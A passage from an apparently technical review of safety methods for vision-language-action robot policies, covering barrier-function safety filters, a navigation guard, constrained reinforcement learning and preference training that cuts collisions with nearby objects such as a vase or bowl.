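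Huang and colleagues address this problem by collecting more diverse demonstrations, so that the policy is better prepared for the situations a filter's corrections leave it in.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle, but the proof rests on several assumptions:

- The vision-language model identifies the right obstacle.
- The depth data are accurate and represent the whole obstacle.
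- The two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper.
- The gripper starts in a safe position and moves as the model predicts.

With full actions, 31.1% of episodes still included a collision, so the assumptions often failed or the collision was outside the guarantee. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception: the model picked the wrong object, the detector located it badly, or the processing removed too many points. AEGIS always discards the farthest 20% of the points, so a vase's handle could be outside the vase's ellipsoid. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

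### Covering more of the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extended AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter also tracks the obstacle in the camera image and updates the obstacle's position every five steps. Across six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, π0.5 collided in 65.6% of episodes without the filter and 27.3% with it. The share of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

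The extra protection lowered task success by 1 to 7 percentage points in the tests where the obstacle moved away or back and forth. On a real low-cost arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

This filter still tracks only one obstacle and leaves the elbow and upper arm uncovered. If someone puts a second vase on the table, the filter may steer the arm away from the first one and into the second.

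Adding constraints for more obstacles can leave the filter with no permitted action. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when safety requirements conflict with the limits of the robot's motors. For example, an arm that brakes at 1 m/s² can't stop a cup moving at 0.5 m/s within the 3 cm left before the vase. When Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter finds no solution, it executes the policy's original action, which removes the protection at a dangerous moment. Some filters add a slack variable that permits a small violation, but this turns a hard constraint into a soft one.

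### When the nearest safe action is to stop

Suppose the goal is directly behind the vase and the policy keeps outputting straight-ahead motion. The filter selects the closest permitted action, which is the same motion at a lower speed. The cup slows down and stops in front of the vase, avoiding a collision but never reaching the goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyzes such undesired resting points, along with filtered systems that circle forever or drift away.

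Another approach is to have the policy generate several actions and choose a safe one, which can work only if at least one of them is safe. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tests selection rules of this kind on SafeVLA policies, checking each candidate for both predicted safety and progress on the task.

In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) used their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, to test six navigation policies for robots that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. They measured how often a risky decision had a safe alternative that the policy scored nearly as high as its preferred action. On the main set of routes, the share was only 0.4% to 4.0%. On a second set with longer routes, it was at most 8.3%.

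The policies' scores also predicted collisions poorly. Depth measurements and a record of where the robot had already been stuck predicted collisions better, though the policies may contain information that their scores don't reflect. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides a barrier filter with a VLA model's attention, which indicates the parts of the image the model relies on.

Pham and colleagues therefore built a guard that makes a larger correction. It uses a written rule to block a forward step if the depth image shows less than 5 cm of clearance or if the robot has already been stuck there. It then turns the robot to the nearest clear direction, tries one step forward and returns control to the policy. In simulations where obstacles block the robot, the guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps and raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. Most of the additional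 successes came from robots that would otherwise have been stuck.

Many simulators let a robot slide along a wall after touching it. In that setting, the guard didn't measurably change the success rate, but the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points. The guard lets some risky steps through to avoid trapping the robot, so it doesn't guarantee safety.

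These results don't transfer directly to arms, because a navigation policy often chooses from a short list of actions, while a filter for an arm can calculate a new one. But an arm heading straight for the vase has a similar problem, because a slight correction won't take it around. Other samples from the cloned policy may not help either. In Push-T, every sample from one flow policy went to the same side. The equivalent of Pham and colleagues' guard would move the cup back and to one side, then let the policy continue.

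### Training with costs

SafeVLA changes the policy instead of its individual actions. It defines safety requirements, provokes many kinds of unsafe behavior in simulation, and uses these situations to train the model with constrained reinforcement learning. In tests where a mobile robot finds and fetches objects, the total cost of violations fell by 83.58% and task success improved slightly, according to Paper Notes' *SafeVLA*, a summary of the study.

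The training bounds only the expected cost, so the policy may still hit the vase occasionally. ShieldVLA tries to reduce these violations. It trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. Training maximizes the reward where the robot can stay safe, and teaches the policy to recover near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the images for safety according to a written rubric, so people don't have to label them. Across five benchmarks, Tayal and Nambi report 57% lower costs than SafeVLA on average and a success rate 0.13 higher.

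Both methods need examples of dangerous behavior, which are expensive to collect with real vases. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA model with costs that a video model predicts for possible actions, so some of the trial and error happens in generated video. The predictions need to be accurate, because the policy won't learn to avoid tipping a vase if the video model doesn't predict that the vase will tip over.

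### Training on pairs of successful runs

Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to improve π0.5 on ten tasks that involve picking up the same bowl. The policy succeeded in 1,577 of 1,600 runs, but in 202 of those successes it broke a safety limit, almost always by pushing another object more than 5 mm. They then made 607 pairs, each matching a safe success with an unsafe one from the same starting position.

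Their training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the safe run more likely relative to the unsafe one. Let *L*(*e*) be the policy's average prediction error on run *e*, where *e*<sup>+</sup> is the safe run and *e*<sup>-</sup> the unsafe one. If Δ*L* is the change in this error since training began, the loss for one pair is

$$\ln\!\Big(1+e^{\,\beta[\Delta L(e^{+})-\Delta L(e^{-})]}\Big)+\lambda L(e^{+}).$$

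The first term starts at ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 200, it drops to 0.13 if the error falls by 0.005 on the safe run and rises by 0.005 on the unsafe one. The second term keeps the policy close to the safe run.

| Training | Task success | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original π0.5 | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Copying successes, safe or not | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Copying randomly chosen safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
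| Copying safe successes, mostly from the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| DPO, average of three training runs | 98.7% | 90.8% |

Copying only safe runs helped little, probably because the loss averages over every recorded moment, and a safe run may differ from an unsafe one only during the one second when the gripper passes the neighboring object. Preference training compares the two runs directly, so the moments they share matter less.

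The three DPO runs reached safety rates of 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%, so more than half of the average gain came from the first run. Each rate is based on 200 episodes, and the improvement in either of the other two runs, taken alone, could be due to chance. The tests used new starting positions but the same ten tasks, so they don't show whether the policy would avoid an unfamiliar obstacle.

The method also needs a safe success to compare with each unsafe one. For the bowl next to the cookie box, three starting positions produced unsafe successes but no safe ones, so they yielded no training pairs. A person could demonstrate a safe solution from those positions.
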